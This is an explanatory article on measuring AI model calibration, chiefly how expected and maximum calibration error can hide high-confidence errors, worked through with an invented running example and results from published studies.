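# Measuring high-confidence errors: worst-case and tail calibration metrics for AI models

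## Confidence, calibration and the average calibration error

Many AI models can estimate the probability, between 0 and 1, that an answer is correct. This estimate is the model's confidence. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives at 0.9 confidence are correct. Researchers usually summarize the gap between confidence and accuracy in a single average, the expected calibration error (ECE). They used ECE on classifiers before applying it to language models, as Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*.

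An average over all answers gives little weight to a small group, even when that group contains the answers people are most likely to act on without checking. Several other metrics therefore focus on the confidence tail, which here always means the answers at the top of the confidence scale, for example those at 0.9 or above. "Tail" does not refer here to rare outcomes, such as the extreme wind speeds that Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) forecast in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, or the extreme quantiles of a time-series forecast.

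### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A classifier computes a probability for every label in a fixed list, and its confidence is the probability of the label it picks. A language model writes free text, where many different strings can express the same answer, so the probability of one string is not the probability that the answer is right. Researchers mostly measure a language model's confidence using token probabilities, a confidence score written in the model's output, or agreement among repeated samples.

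A language model's closest equivalent to a classifier's class probabilities is its token probabilities. The model builds text out of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. On multiple-choice questions, these are easy to convert into a confidence for each option. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, a study of 16 African languages and English, rescaled the probabilities of the option letters to add up to 1. Longer answers are harder to score because the probability of a whole sentence is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks with every extra token. Ten tokens at 0.9 each have a product of about 0.35. The usual fix, which Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, is to take the geometric mean instead, which gives 0.9 for the ten-token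 answer. These methods all require the model's internal probabilities, which the companies behind many closed models do not provide in full.

Anyone with a chat window can ask a model to state its confidence as a number. Shorinwa and colleagues report that the replies mostly fall between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five. In a variant called P(True), the user shows the model its own finished answer and asks how likely it is to be true. The stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept two models' answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words. The number changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and the rephrasing alone moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across the 0.8 threshold.

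Agreement measures confidence without needing a number from the model. The experimenter asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and takes the share of samples that give the same answer. Grimbly drew ten samples per question; Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of fifty. With few samples the scale is coarse (three samples allow only four values). A model can also repeat a mistake as consistently as a fact. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, all three extra samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight.

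A confidence score therefore depends on both the model and the method used to obtain it, and it applies to one particular answer. Hu and colleagues distinguish confidence from uncertainty, by which they mean how widely a model's beliefs spread over all possible answers, though Shorinwa and colleagues treat the two words as mostly interchangeable. The metrics below all require one number for one answer.

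### What calibration means

The standard definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A model is perfectly calibrated if

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Out of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, a calibrated model should get about 80 right. This match between confidence and accuracy has to hold at each confidence level separately. A model with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 70% can still be badly calibrated if it is overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others. Calibration also depends on the population of questions, so a model that is well calibrated on trivia may be poorly calibrated on contract law.

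Calibration is also different from accuracy. Grimbly gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question. The model is almost perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to keep because every answer has the same score. More accurate models are also not always better calibrated. Among the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test with 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

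The running example from here on is an invented data set in which a model has answered 10,000 questions, each with one of only four confidence values.

| Group | Answers | Confidence | Share right | Wrong answers | Wrong answers expected at that confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 0.55 | 55% | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| B | 4,000 | 0.75 | 75% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| C | 1,800 | 0.95 | 95% | 90 | 90 |
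| D | 200 | 0.99 | 80% | 40 | 2 |

Groups A, B and C are exactly calibrated, but Group D is not. Its answers have the highest confidence, yet one in five is wrong. Overall, the model is right 70.7% of the time, with an average confidence of 71.1%.

### Reliability diagrams and bins

The traditional way to show calibration is a reliability diagram, which plots confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The model is overconfident where points fall below the diagonal and underconfident where they fall above it. In the running example, three points lie on the diagonal and a fourth, at the far right, lies well below it.

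Real confidences rarely take only four values. If every answer has a slightly different confidence, each confidence level has only one answer, which is too few to estimate accuracy. So researchers divide the confidence scale into ranges, called bins, and group the answers in each. A bin's calibration gap is the difference between its share of correct answers and its average confidence.

Confidences can be divided into bins in different ways. Guo and colleagues use equal-width bins that include their upper edge, so the last of ten bins runs from just above 0.9 to 1 inclusive. In the running example, this puts groups C and D in the same bin, with an average confidence of 0.954 and an accuracy of 0.935. Twenty bins would separate them, but only just, because 0.95 is then the upper edge of the second-to-last bin. The alternative is equal-mass bins, which all hold the same number of answers. Grimbly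 uses fifteen of these, arguing that equal-width bins give biased estimates when the confidences bunch together or the sample is small.

The choice of bins can change the plot. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) shows this by plotting one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and offers a method that works without choosing bins in advance. The method fits a step curve to the data, requiring only that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, and each flat step acts as a bin. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a later paper that recommends the same method, describes binning as unstable and full of ad hoc decisions, which seems fair. But the requirement can hide a drop in accuracy at high confidence. In the running example, accuracy falls from 95% in group C to 80% in group D, so the method would merge the two groups into one step at 93.5% and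 the plot would not show the drop.

A reliability diagram also does not show how many answers each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues mention. Group D's point looks as important as group A's, even though it has a twentieth of the answers behind it. To address this, they printed a histogram of the confidences above the diagram.

### The expected calibration error

ECE condenses the diagram into one number, and it does take the size of the bins into account. With n answers in total, and nₘ of them in bin m,

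ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

where accₘ is the share of correct answers in the bin and confₘ the average confidence. In words, it is the average calibration gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. The bars around the difference mean that its sign does not matter, so claiming too little counts as much as claiming too much. An ECE of 0 is the best possible score.

Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) introduced the measure in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, using ten bins. They also introduced the maximum calibration error, which reports only the largest gap. Most people cite their later paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, for both. The original version was for yes-or-no predictions and compared the predicted probability of "yes" with how often "yes" occurred. Guo and colleagues instead applied the formula to the model's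 confidence in whichever label it picks. A predicted 0.02 for "yes" is near the bottom of the scale in the original version, but in the newer one it becomes a confidence of 0.98 in "no", near the top. Work on language models follows the newer version, with "correct" and "incorrect" as the outcomes.

For the running example, with one bin per group, the sum is

0.40 × 0 + 0.40 × 0 + 0.18 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.19 = 0.0038.

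Group D has a large gap of 0.19 but holds only 2% of the answers, so the model's average gap is less than half a percentage point. Ten equal-width bins give the same result, because the shared bin for groups C and D has a gap of 0.019 and a weight of 0.20. With other numbers, the results could differ. If group C had been right more often than its confidence implied, its surplus of correct answers would have offset group D's shortfall in the shared bin, and ten bins would have given a lower ECE than twenty.

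An ECE is meaningful only alongside the method that produced the confidences. Meyer and colleagues computed it for DeepSeek Flash on the same 99 questions and got 0.029 with stated confidence, 0.064 with agreement among samples and 0.133 with P(True). For Claude Sonnet 5 the figures were 0.048, 0.144 and 0.075, so the order of the methods also differed between the models. These values are rough because each model made fewer than ten errors, but the differences are large enough that an ECE reported without its method is hard to interpret.

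ECE also complicates comparisons between models because it depends on accuracy as well as on how a model assigns confidence. Part of a stronger model's apparent advantage in calibration comes from making fewer mistakes. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the simplest case, a model that gives every answer the same confidence q and is right with frequency a. Such a model's ECE is |a − q|. If two models both give every answer 0.95 confidence, the one with 90% accuracy has an ECE of 0.05 and the one with 70% accuracy has an ECE of 0.25. In 40 comparisons between pairs of real models, Yang and colleagues found that the larger the difference in accuracy, the larger the more accurate model's advantage in ECE tended to be, with a correlation of −0.67.

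### Confident errors and overconfidence

People often call a model "confidently wrong" without distinguishing high-confidence errors from overconfidence. A high-confidence error is a single wrong answer at or above some chosen confidence. Overconfidence means more wrong answers at a given confidence than that confidence allows. Overconfidence in this sense can only be shown for a group of answers, because a single mistake at 0.99 is compatible with perfect calibration.

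A calibrated model still makes confident errors. If it gives a million answers at 99% confidence, about 10,000 of them will be wrong, and if none were wrong, the model would be underconfident. Someone who reads only those 10,000 errors could wrongly conclude that the model is overconfident.

Not every paper uses "overconfident" in this sense. Ding calls a model over-confident when high agreement among its samples coincides with errors, but says that this is not miscalibration in the formal sense because the agreement score was never meant as a probability. That definition is reasonable for an audit of agreement scores.

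In the running example, groups C and D show the difference between high-confidence errors and overconfidence. Group C contains 90 errors at a confidence of 0.95, more than twice as many as group D, but it shows no overconfidence because exactly 90 errors are expected in 1,800 answers at that confidence. Group D contains 40 errors, while only 2 are expected in 200 answers at 0.99. Chance would move the expected count up or down by one or two, which is far too little to explain 40 errors.

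The two groups' errors also need different remedies. Lowering the confidence of group D from 0.99 to 0.80 would make the model perfectly calibrated, but users would still get the same 40 wrong answers. This change would not affect the 90 errors in group C, where the confidence of 0.95 is already accurate. Reducing the number of errors at that confidence would require a more accurate model, or one that assigns lower confidence to those of the 1,800 answers most likely to be wrong.

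Group D's surplus of 38 errors accounts for the entire ECE (38 / 10,000 = 0.0038). That is a small number compared with the 10,000 answers, or even with the model's 2,930 mistakes, but all 38 are among the 200 answers in which the model expressed the most confidence.

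## How a low average error can hide confident mistakes

The running example has an ECE of 0.0038, even though one in five of the model's most confident answers is wrong. Group D has little effect on the ECE because it is small. A low ECE can also hide confident mistakes when they are spread over a large group, when they all fall on one kind of question, or when the model's confidence never varies.

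### Small groups

Group D's gap of 0.19 adds very little to the ECE because the group holds only 2% of the answers. If all 200 were wrong, the gap would be 0.99, but the ECE would still be only 0.0198.

A tiny gap in a large group has the same effect. If group D were perfectly calibrated and group A were right 54% of the time instead of 55%, group A would contain 40 extra errors. The ECE would be 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.0040, which makes this new model slightly worse than the original. Most users would disagree. They already knew that group A's answers were little better than a coin toss, so 1,840 errors instead of 1,800 would hardly change how they treat them. With the original model, they would find 40 errors in group D where they expected 2.

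Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) prove in *Beyond ECE* that expected calibration error (ECE) over N answers can be below 1/N while a score that weights errors by confidence is arbitrarily large.

### Small gaps near certainty

ECE also treats a gap of 0.02 between confidence and accuracy the same at every confidence level. If a model gives 10,000 answers, all at 0.99 confidence, and 97% are right, its ECE is 0.02, but it makes 300 errors when only 100 would be expected at that confidence. The table repeats the calculation for other confidence levels, each time with 10,000 answers and an ECE of 0.02.

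| Confidence of all answers | Errors allowed | Actual errors | Actual ÷ allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 4,500 | 4,700 | 1.04 |
| 0.75 | 2,500 | 2,700 | 1.08 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 700 | 1.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 300 | 3 |
| 0.999 | 10 | 210 | 21 |

For an overconfident group, the last column equals 1 + gap / (1 − confidence), so for a given gap it grows quickly as confidence approaches 1. Martin-Maroto and colleagues argue that a gap should therefore be judged relative to 1 − confidence, the error rate implied by the model's confidence.

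Every row of the table has 200 surplus errors, so giving the rows the same ECE makes sense if each error does the same harm. But people use confidence to decide which answers to check. Someone who can tolerate one error in 100 would accept the answers at 0.99 unchecked and get three in 100. The same person would check the answers at 0.55 anyway and catch the surplus errors along with the rest.

### Do most answers have low confidence?

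Martin-Maroto and colleagues also claim that ECE misses the confidence tail because low-confidence bins hold the most answers. The running example fits this pattern, with 80% of the answers at 0.55 or 0.75 confidence, but the claim is doubtful in general, even for the classifiers in their own experiments. These used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and averaged 86% accuracy over 15 datasets. If their average confidence was also about 86%, at most 29% of the answers could have had a confidence below 0.5.

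Language models often state high confidence in their answers, including wrong ones. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on general-knowledge questions, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers covered between 78% and 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68.4% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42.1%, of which 85% were right. Smaller models can be more extreme. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

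In such data, the most confident answers dominate the ECE. Gemini's answers at 100 contribute roughly 0.684 × 0.21 = 0.14 of its total ECE of 0.15, and GPT-5.2's answers at 95 contribute about half of its ECE of 0.08. When most answers are near the top of the scale, averaging cannot hide a large gap between confidence and accuracy there, and Gemini's ECE is plainly bad. A small gap can still go unnoticed, as with the 300 errors among the 10,000 answers at 0.99.

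How easily a low average error hides confident mistakes depends on how the experimenter measures confidence. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found that stated confidence and a version of P(True) both clustered at the extremes, while agreement among 16 samples spread over the whole scale. With agreement scores, high-confidence answers can therefore be a small share of the total, which makes it easier for the average to hide their errors.

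### Errors that cancel between kinds of question

Overconfidence on one kind of question can offset underconfidence on another. Suppose a model gives 0.95 confidence to 5,000 history questions and 5,000 legal questions, and gets all the history questions right but only 90% of the legal ones. Its pooled accuracy is 95%, so the calibration gap is zero, but it gets 500 legal questions wrong when 0.95 confidence implies only 250 errors. Group C in the running example could have the same problem, because all 90 of its errors could fall in one half of its 1,800 answers without changing the data in the table.

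Narrower bins cannot separate the two kinds of question, because both have the same confidence. Recalibrating by confidence cannot separate them either, because any rule that replaces 0.95 with another number changes both kinds equally. ECE shares this weakness with every metric that uses only confidence and correctness, including those designed for the confidence tail.

Splitting the data by subject helps only if someone already knows which subjects to compare. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) look for miscalibrated groups automatically. For each question, they subtract the model's confidence from the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 0.95 confidence, a wrong answer gives −0.95 and a right one gives +0.05. A single difference is mostly noise, so they average over similar questions, and a negative average indicates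 overconfidence.

The difficult part is deciding which questions are similar. A small neural network takes the language model's internal representation of each question and learns to arrange the questions so that the local average errors are as far from zero as possible, in either direction. This separates questions whose errors would cancel if averaged together. Placing every question on its own would also prevent cancellation, so the training penalizes neighbourhoods with a combined weight of less than 20 questions.

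The first test of the method used 10,000 artificial data points in three clusters, one overconfident, one calibrated and one underconfident. At a confidence of 0.95, the true accuracies in the clusters would be about 87%, 95% and 98%. The reliability diagram for all the points together looked nearly calibrated. The method wasn't given the cluster labels, but its estimates of the gaps between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with the true gaps.

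The main study tested 12 language models on four datasets, for 48 combinations. Three of the datasets were multiple-choice tests, and in the fourth the model had to predict which of two replies a person preferred. For each combination, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar picked out two groups of questions, those with a local average below −0.05 and those with one above +0.05. They then compared the calibration error in the worse group with the error over all test questions, using a smoothed form of ECE that needs no bins. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the worse group's error was higher by at least 0.06. For Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, the difference was 0.12. But in 19 combinations the confidence interval for the difference included zero, so this kind of cancellation is common but not universal.

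The groups are sizable. The paper reports that they average 41% of the test questions across the 18 combinations, although the sizes it lists for the individual combinations average only about 26%. Each group contained a mixture of subjects in the one case where the researchers compared the groups with subject labels.

A search for badly calibrated groups will find some by chance, so the researchers repeated the procedure on six combinations after shuffling the right and wrong labels in the training data. In three of the six, the difference disappeared. For Qwen3-8B on the preference task, the difference fell from 0.135 to 0.063, still above the 0.06 cutoff used to count the 18 combinations. The effect looks real in all six, but some of the combinations that barely passed the cutoff may have passed only because of the search.

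The study used base models, which lack the later training that turns a model into an assistant, partly because their confidence spreads more widely over the scale. It also pooled all confidence levels. Its results are good evidence that errors cancel between kinds of question, but they do not show how often this happens among answers with confidence above 0.9.

### Confidence that never varies

A model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, like the one in Grimbly's example, has an ECE of zero. Matta and colleagues make the same point with a similar metric that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them.

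If the model in the running example gave its overall accuracy, 0.707, as its confidence for all 10,000 answers, its ECE would improve from 0.0038 to 0, but its confidence would no longer distinguish group C's answers from group A's.

A model that is right 97% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.97 is not overconfident, but it makes 300 high-confidence errors in 10,000 answers. Because every answer has the same confidence, the scores can't help anyone find those errors. If the model always gave 1.00 instead, its ECE would still be only 0.03. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high.

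If accuracy drops to 60% on harder questions and the model still gives a confidence of 0.97 every time, the ECE rises to 0.37. On the three difficult fact-checking datasets that Wang and colleagues used, stated confidence had an ECE between 0.20 and 0.47. A low ECE on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated the same model will be on harder material.

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) treats confidence stuck at the top of the scale as a failure of validity rather than of calibration, because such scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. That distinction seems right, and validity needs a different measure. The usual one is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Constant confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5,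 the same as guessing. On 1,500 hard factual questions, Matta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.83 for agreement among samples.

### What a low ECE rules out

ECE does limit how bad any one bin can be. It is a sum of terms that are never negative, so no single term can exceed the total. If a bin holds a share w of the answers, then

calibration gap in the bin ≤ ECE / w.

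If a model's ECE is 0.02, the gap between confidence and accuracy can be at most 0.04 in a bin with half of all answers and at most 0.20 in a bin with a tenth of them. In a bin with 2% of the answers, the gap can be any size up to the maximum of 1. A low ECE can therefore hide only gaps that are small or affect few answers. Small gaps still matter when confidence is near 1. At a confidence of 0.99, a gap of 0.04 means five errors in 100 answers instead of one.

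The same limit applies to several bins taken together. For all answers at or above a confidence threshold, w is the coverage. In the running example, 20% of the answers have a confidence of at least 0.9, so their combined gap can be at most 0.0038 / 0.20 = 0.019, and the actual gap equals this limit. Readers can do this calculation if the coverage is published with the ECE. The limit does not apply to groups chosen by other criteria, such as subject. The legal questions made up half of the data and had a gap of 0.05, even though the ECE was zero.

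The limit is also only as reliable as the ECE it is based on, and the ECE depends on how the answers are binned. For GPT-5.2's answers on MMLU, Dai and Wang computed an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten equal-mass bins. The lowest figure would suggest a limit half as large as the highest.

ECE also puts an upper limit on the damage from trusting a model's confidence. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) calls measures that guarantee such a limit "actionable". Suppose every accepted wrong answer costs $1,000. Someone who accepts all 10,000 answers in the running example and estimates the cost from the stated confidence will underestimate it by an average of $3.80 per answer, which is $1,000 times the ECE. The total shortfall is $38,000, and all of it comes from group D, where it averages $190 per answer.

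The ECE can guarantee this for every possible decision only if it compares confidence with accuracy at each exact confidence value, without bins. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) agree in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that ECE is informative for decisions, but point out that in many practical cases it cannot be estimated from data.

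## The largest gap: maximum calibration error

The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest calibration gap instead of the average one, so a small group of badly overconfident answers counts in full. Guo and colleagues define it as a maximum over every confidence value:

MCE = max |P(answer is correct | confidence = p) − p|, over all p from 0 to 1.

They suggest MCE for high-risk uses, where people depend on the model's confidence and may want to keep even the worst gap small. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues did not give that reason when they introduced MCE. They presented it as a simple statistic for evaluating classifiers and defined it only over bins. In the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) still recommends MCE for risk-averse applications, but prefers ECE for comparing models because outliers affect ECE less.

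As with ECE, a finite data set requires bins, so in practice researchers take the largest gap in any bin:

MCE = maxₘ |accₘ − confₘ|

MCE computes each bin's accuracy and average confidence the same way as ECE, but it doesn't weight bins by size. A bin with three answers counts as much as a bin with 3,000. This lets MCE reveal miscalibration in a small group of answers, but it also causes most of the metric's problems.

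### How the choice of bins changes the result

In the running example, the largest gap over exact confidence values is 0.19, for group D. The binned version gives this value only if groups C and D fall in different bins.

| Bins | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| Ten of equal width | 0.0038 | 0.019 |
| Fifteen of equal width | 0.0038 | 0.019 |
| Twenty of equal width, upper edge included | 0.0038 | 0.19 |
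| Twenty of equal width, lower edge included | 0.0038 | 0.019 |

In a bin that holds only groups C and D, the 1,800 well-calibrated answers reduce the gap to 0.019. Twenty bins separate the two groups only if each bin includes its upper edge, and the MCE is then ten times as high. The ECE is the same in every row, so someone who reports only ECE would not notice that the choice of binning affects the MCE.

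Splitting a bin can raise the MCE but never lower it. A bin's signed gap is a weighted average of the signed gaps of its parts, so at least one part has a gap as large as the whole bin's or larger. Using more bins therefore can't lower the MCE if the new edges include all the old ones, as they do when each of ten bins is split in two.

MCE becomes useless when the bins are so narrow that each answer gets its own. A wrong answer then has a gap equal to its confidence, and a right answer has a gap of 1 minus its confidence. For a model whose confidence stays above 0.5, the MCE is the confidence of its most confident mistake. Even a perfectly calibrated model with thousands of answers at around 0.99 would have an MCE of about 0.99. With very narrow bins, MCE therefore detects high-confidence errors rather than overconfidence.

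### Guo's two tables

Guo and colleagues published ECE and MCE for the same image and text classifiers, before and after several methods of recalibration, using fifteen bins throughout. One classifier was a 110-layer ResNet, a type of neural network. They tested it on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a data set with ten kinds of object.

| Recalibration method | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60% | 33.78% |
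| Histogram binning | 0.58% | 26.87% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.81% | 7.80% |
| Bayesian binning | 0.54% | 72.64% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.83% | 8.56% |

Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, measured on separate data. Bayesian binning averages many such binnings, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. Isotonic regression fits a step curve that never falls. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a single fitted number before converting them to probabilities.

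Bayesian binning has the best ECE in the table and by far the worst MCE. It did better on MCE in a 2015 paper by Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues, who invented both the method and MCE. They tested it on 30 data sets with three kinds of classifier, and it ranked significantly better than histogram binning, isotonic regression and an older method called Platt scaling on both ECE and MCE. Their tasks were yes-or-no, and Guo and colleagues had to adapt the method to ten classes, which may explain part of the difference.

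The more likely explanation is a nearly empty bin. Because the ECE is 0.54%, a bin with a gap of 72.64% can hold at most 0.54 / 72.64 = 0.74% of the photographs, or about 74 out of 10,000. It may have held only one. In that case, the same MCE could come from overconfidence (a wrong answer at a confidence of 0.7264) or underconfidence (a right answer at 0.2736).

The network classified almost 94% of the photographs correctly. After recalibration, its average confidence must have been close to that, which leaves few photographs for the lower-confidence bins. Some bins can therefore be nearly empty even with a test set of 10,000.

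The ranking of the methods also changes from one classifier to the next. Bayesian binning has a lower MCE than temperature scaling in seven of the 19 combinations of model and data set, and a higher one in the other twelve. For a model that rated the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 6.71% to 2.56% but raised the MCE from 27.85% to 44.75%. Guo and colleagues put the MCE results in the supplement and warned in the caption that the metric seems very sensitive to the binning and is less suited to small test sets, though their own numbers justify a stronger warning.

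Researchers kept using MCE with small test sets. *ChatGPT Prompting Cannot Estimate Predictive Uncertainty in High-Resource Languages* (Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro, 2023) collected 300 answers per task in each of five languages. When ChatGPT classified the sentiment of tweets, German had the lowest ECE of the five languages (10.1 on a scale of 0 to 100) and the highest MCE (55.0). On common-sense questions, the MCE was exactly 60 in three languages and 40 in the other two. If a bin contains a single answer with a stated confidence of 60%, its gap is 60 when the answer is wrong and 40 when it is right. The entire difference between the languages may therefore come from a handful of answers, and Pelucchi and Valdenegro-Toro suspected that small bins were the cause.

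### Why a maximum exaggerates

Chance makes a bin's measured accuracy a little too high or too low. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, explain why this inflates calibration errors. Because the gap is measured as an absolute value, noise in either direction produces a positive gap even when the true gap is zero, so the deviations can't cancel out. ECE has this bias too, but it gives small bins little weight. MCE is the largest measured gap, which often comes from the bin with the most noise.

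For a bin of n answers at confidence p from a calibrated model, the typical size of the noise is √(p(1 − p)/n). With five answers at 0.9, the possible accuracies are 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, so the gap is at least 0.1 whatever happens. The chance that three or fewer of the five are right, for a gap of 0.3 or more, is

1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.081.

Even though the model is perfectly calibrated, the chance of a gap this large is about 8% in one bin and 57% in at least one of ten such bins.

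The noise is also greatest in the middle of the confidence scale. Five answers at a confidence of 0.5 have a 37.5% chance of showing a gap of at least 0.3. When all the bins are small, the largest gap is therefore more likely to come from mid-confidence answers than from high-confidence ones. This is a serious drawback for a metric that people recommend for high-risk uses.

A single answer can determine the MCE. Suppose the model in the running example answers one more question with a confidence of 0.65 and gets it wrong. No other answer falls in that bin, with either ten or twenty bins, so the MCE jumps to 0.65, while the ECE rises only from 0.0038 to 0.0039. If the answer had been right, the MCE would have been 0.35. In both cases, one answer out of 10,001 determines the MCE, and the 38 surplus errors in group D don't affect it.

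### Direction and location

More data would reduce the noise, but some of MCE's problems would remain. One is that it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If group B in the running example were right 95% of the time instead of 75%, users would get 800 more correct answers. But group B's gap would be 0.20, larger than group D's 0.19, so the MCE would rise slightly. The score would then reflect group B's underconfidence, and fixing group D completely would not change it.

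MCE also doesn't show where on the confidence scale the largest gap lies. Like ECE, it treats a gap of a given size the same at every confidence level, even though such a gap matters most near certainty. A gap of 0.02 at a confidence of 0.99 doesn't affect the MCE if a bin in the middle of the scale has a gap of 0.05.

For reasons like these, some researchers have stopped reporting MCE. Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Socrates Loss*, propose a way to train classifiers with an extra "unknown" class and evaluate it on both accuracy and calibration. They define MCE in an appendix but don't use it, because sparsely filled bins or rare events can influence it disproportionately and make it unstable or misleading. They accept that MCE may be useful alongside other metrics in high-stakes settings.

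Their concern about sparse bins is justified. Their objection about rare events is harder to accept, since a worst-case metric is meant to capture rare but severe failures. Instead, they report ECE, a version of ECE with bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, and a version that averages over the classes. All of these are averages, so the paper has no measure of the worst case.

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, which describes a system for monitoring hospital patients, takes the opposite view of sparse bins. It points out that few patients may have scores near the risk score at which staff act, and that a bin with few cases can hide a large error. But it leaves MCE out of its tables and relies on a reliability diagram to show the same information. That seems reasonable for a single system, because a reader can see where the gap is and in which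 direction, but it is less practical for comparing dozens of models.

### Simple repairs

The easiest fix is to ignore bins with too few answers. A minimum of 100 answers per bin would remove the stray answer at 0.65 from the running example and return the MCE to 0.19. In a bin of that size, typical noise is 0.05 at a confidence of 0.5 and 0.03 at 0.9. But a minimum of 250 would also remove group D and reduce the MCE to zero. Anyone who sets a minimum should report how many answers it excluded and at what confidence.

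Equal-count bins avoid the problem of nearly empty bins. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several medical centres, computes MCE with fifteen equal-count bins, because equal-width bins can leave the high-confidence range empty when one class is much rarer than the other. But a small group may have to share its bin with other answers. With ten equal-count bins in the running example, the top bin holds all 200 answers from group D and 800 from group C. If group C's errors are spread evenly, the bin's gap is 0.038, a fifth of group D's true gap.

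With fifty equal-count bins, group D has a bin to itself and the gap of 0.19 reappears. But each bin now has only 200 answers, and chance alone would typically produce a largest gap of about 0.08 among the calibrated groups. Group D's gap is clearly larger than that, but a gap of 0.05 in the tail would not stand out. Equal-count bins also work badly when a model states only a few different confidence values. If two thirds of its answers have a stated confidence of 100, most of the bins contain only those answers, and the boundaries between these bins are arbitrary.

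Keeping the sign of the gap distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. The largest value of confidence minus accuracy measures the worst overconfidence, and the largest value of accuracy minus confidence measures the worst underconfidence. If group B were right 95% of the time, these would be 0.19 and 0.20. The oral cancer study assesses direction without bins, by fitting a curve that relates the predicted probabilities to the outcomes. A slope below 1 indicates overconfident probabilities. But a single slope describes the whole scale, so it can't show which confidence levels are miscalibrated.

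The simplest way to find out whether the worst gap affects the answers people trust is to compute MCE only for the top bins. In the running example, with one bin for confidences above 0.90 and up to 0.95 and another for everything higher, the gaps are 0 and 0.19. The problem therefore lies above 0.95, and the stray answer at 0.65 no longer affects the score. Evaluators have to fix the bins before they look at the results, because moving an edge past 0.95 can change the score tenfold. Cutoff calibration error removes the need to choose bins by checking every interval of confidence, and it multiplies each gap by the interval's share of the answers.

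### Guarantees for all bins at once

None of these repairs shows how much of the largest gap is due to chance. Judging that requires a margin of error for every bin, and the margins have to hold for all the bins together, since the maximum could come from any of them.

Gupta and Ramdas prove a guarantee of this kind for histogram binning. The method sorts n answers with known outcomes by confidence and divides them into B equal-count bins. It then gives each new answer a confidence equal to the accuracy of its bin. The recalibrated model can produce only B different confidence values, so the maximum over them can be estimated. With probability at least 1 − α, the true accuracy at every one of those values is within ε of the value itself, so the model's true MCE is at most ε.

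The proof combines two standard results. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the accuracy measured on m independent answers can be from the true accuracy. The probability that it is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²). With B bins, the probability that at least one is off by that much is at most B times as large. Setting 2Be^(−2mε²) equal to α and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2B/α) / (2m) ),

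where m is n/B, rounded down, minus 1. For ten bins and a 10% risk of failure, 2,900 answers are enough for a margin of 0.1.

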